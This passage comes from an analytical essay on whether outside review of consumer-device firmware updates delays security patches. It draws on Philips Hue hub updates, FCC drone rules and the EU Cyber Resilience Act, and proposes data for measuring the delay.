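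The episode is weaker evidence against outside review than it first appears. The FCC's rule was a ban under which no reviewer could approve an update, so it doesn't show how long a competent review takes. It does show that people who write rules about modified devices can forget about patches, and that owners then depend on the agency to notice. When the FCC had to choose between risks, it accepted the risk of unchecked updates. National security agencies had warned that a robot's functions could change for the worse after sale, yet the FCC lets makers of the listed robots send them code until 2029, mostly without showing it to anyone. The agency has tentatively concluded that this adds no national security risk, which is hard to reconcile with the reasons for listing the robots.

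### How often updates come and how long reviews take

Household devices can change often. The Hue Bridge Pro, the hub that lets Philips Hue lamps detect motion, received at least five firmware releases between 22 October 2025 and 4 June 2026, an average of at least one every eight weeks. Philips Hue published the first two 14 days apart. The Quest 2 headset changed faster, with about three versions a month.

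Of the reviews described earlier, automated tests take an estimated 48 hours or less, a European data protection authority's answer takes eight weeks or more, and the review of the AirPods hearing aid took 283 days. None of these is a review of a security patch, and the AirPods review is a poor guide to how long one would take, since a patch needs no clinical study.

A review also accounts for only part of the time a flaw stays open. The maker has to learn about the flaw and write a fix, and owners have to install it. Suppose these steps take 90 days. A two-day test would then lengthen the exposure by about 2%, an eight-week review would lengthen it by 62%, and a 283-day review would more than quadruple it. A review of fixed length adds proportionally more when the other steps are faster. If they took a week, even the two-day test would lengthen the exposure by nearly 30%.

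The harm from a delay also depends on who knows about the flaw. A few days may not matter much if only the maker and the researcher who reported it know. But if attackers are already using the flaw, every day matters, and it makes more sense to release the patch first and examine it afterwards.

### Separating fixes from features

One remedy is to let security updates through at once and check only feature updates. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) partly supports this approach by requiring makers to fix vulnerabilities without delay and, "where technically feasible", to provide security updates separately from updates that change functions. The aim is to let users get a patch without having to accept a new function.

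Makers have practical reasons for combining security fixes with new features. If the firmware is a single block, the maker has to rebuild all of it to send a fix, and the rebuilt firmware includes any radio sensing its programmers have added in the meantime. To send the hypothetical bulb a fix without sensing, the maker would have to keep the old code, put the same fix into both versions and test both. After three optional features, each building on the last, it would be maintaining four versions. If owners could accept or refuse ten features independently, there would be 1,024 combinations.

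The bulb's protection against old firmware makes this harder. An owner who tried firmware 2.0 and disliked the sensing could not go back to version 1.2, even if it had all the latest patches, unless the maker had numbered the two lines of firmware to allow it.

Some security fixes can't be separated from other changes. The fix may exist only in a newer version of a software component that also behaves differently, or a lamp, its hub and its app may all have to change together. But maintaining a second version of a bulb's firmware is technically feasible. The burden is mostly financial, and the CRA's wording contains no exception for makers that would rather not pay for it. A maker will probably argue otherwise, and it is the first to decide whether a fix can be separated.

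An easier solution is to send the security patch and the new function in one package, but leave the function off until it has passed its check and the owner has agreed. The patch then arrives immediately. Makers already do something close to this. Updates for two Hue hubs after December 2025 brought minor improvements and prepared the hubs for a feature due to appear in the app later, Notebookcheck reports. However, devices fill up with dormant functions, which may have flaws of their own. The approach also works only if switching a function on triggers a check.

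Someone has to be able to tell a security update from a feature update, and the published descriptions are not much help. On 5 November 2025, Philips Hue described a fix for a pairing problem and "several small changes behind the scenes". Those changes were very likely harmless, but the same phrase could describe almost anything. A fast route for security patches would need an exact list of what has changed, which the maker could give to an authority in confidence if publishing it would help attackers. The authority could then examine a random sample of these updates after release and penalise makers that had used the fast route for other kinds of update.

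### The update that disabled Hue hubs

Releasing updates without review can also cause harm. On 4 June 2026 Philips Hue began distributing version 2071353020 for the Hue Bridge Pro, according to Hueblog's *Firmware Update May Cause the Hue Bridge Pro to Stop Working*. The company again promised "several small changes". After the update, only a red light still worked on some hubs. They no longer responded to switches or the app, and restarting them did not help. Ars Technica's *Firmware update bricks Hue Bridge Pro devices; Philips gives free replacements* (2026) confirmed that the firmware was responsible.

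Hueblog's *Philips Hue Fixes Hue Bridge Pro Update Bug* reports that fewer than 100 hubs worldwide were affected, by the company's own count, and that the company later released a corrected version. The failure was a nuisance for those owners, because setting up lights and accessories again can take hours. The harm would have been much greater if the device had been an alarm system or the fault had affected every hub.

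A laboratory would probably not have caught this fault. If the update had broken 100 of the 100,000 hubs that installed it, a tester with ten hubs would have had about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and would have needed around 3,000 hubs for a 95% chance. Sending the update to a small share of owners first and watching for hubs that stop responding is a better defence against rare faults, and it delays a patch by only a few days. An outside check is more useful for something that every copy of the firmware does, such as sending viewing data to the maker.

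The failure also affected security indirectly. Notebookcheck recommended turning off automatic updates until the maker fixed the problem. That was sensible advice for keeping the lights working, but owners who followed it would also have stopped receiving patches, and some probably never turned updates back on. Bad updates can therefore delay later security fixes, just as reviews can, and a check that prevented enough bad updates might speed up patching overall.

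### Data that would settle the question

To calculate what share of the total delay came from review, researchers would need five dates for each flaw in a large sample: when the maker learned of the flaw, when it finished the fix, when it submitted the fix for review, when it released the fix, and when the fix reached half of the devices in use. They would also need to record how many fixes were bundled with new functions and how many updates disabled devices.

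Since September 2026, makers have had to warn EU authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a final report within 14 days of having a remedy. Authorities could publish how long remedies took without naming the products. Because there is hardly any outside review of updates now, these figures would be a useful baseline for judging whether such review delays fixes.

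Researchers could use rule changes to measure the effect of review itself. The NFC Forum shortened its certification of phones' operating-system updates in March 2025, so researchers could check whether the affected phones have received patches sooner since then. They could also compare how many firmware updates drone makers released before, during and after the 26 days without a waiver. A drop during those days would show that the ban had delayed updates. If there was no drop, makers may have ignored the rule or had nothing ready to release, and researchers would need the makers' internal records to find out which.
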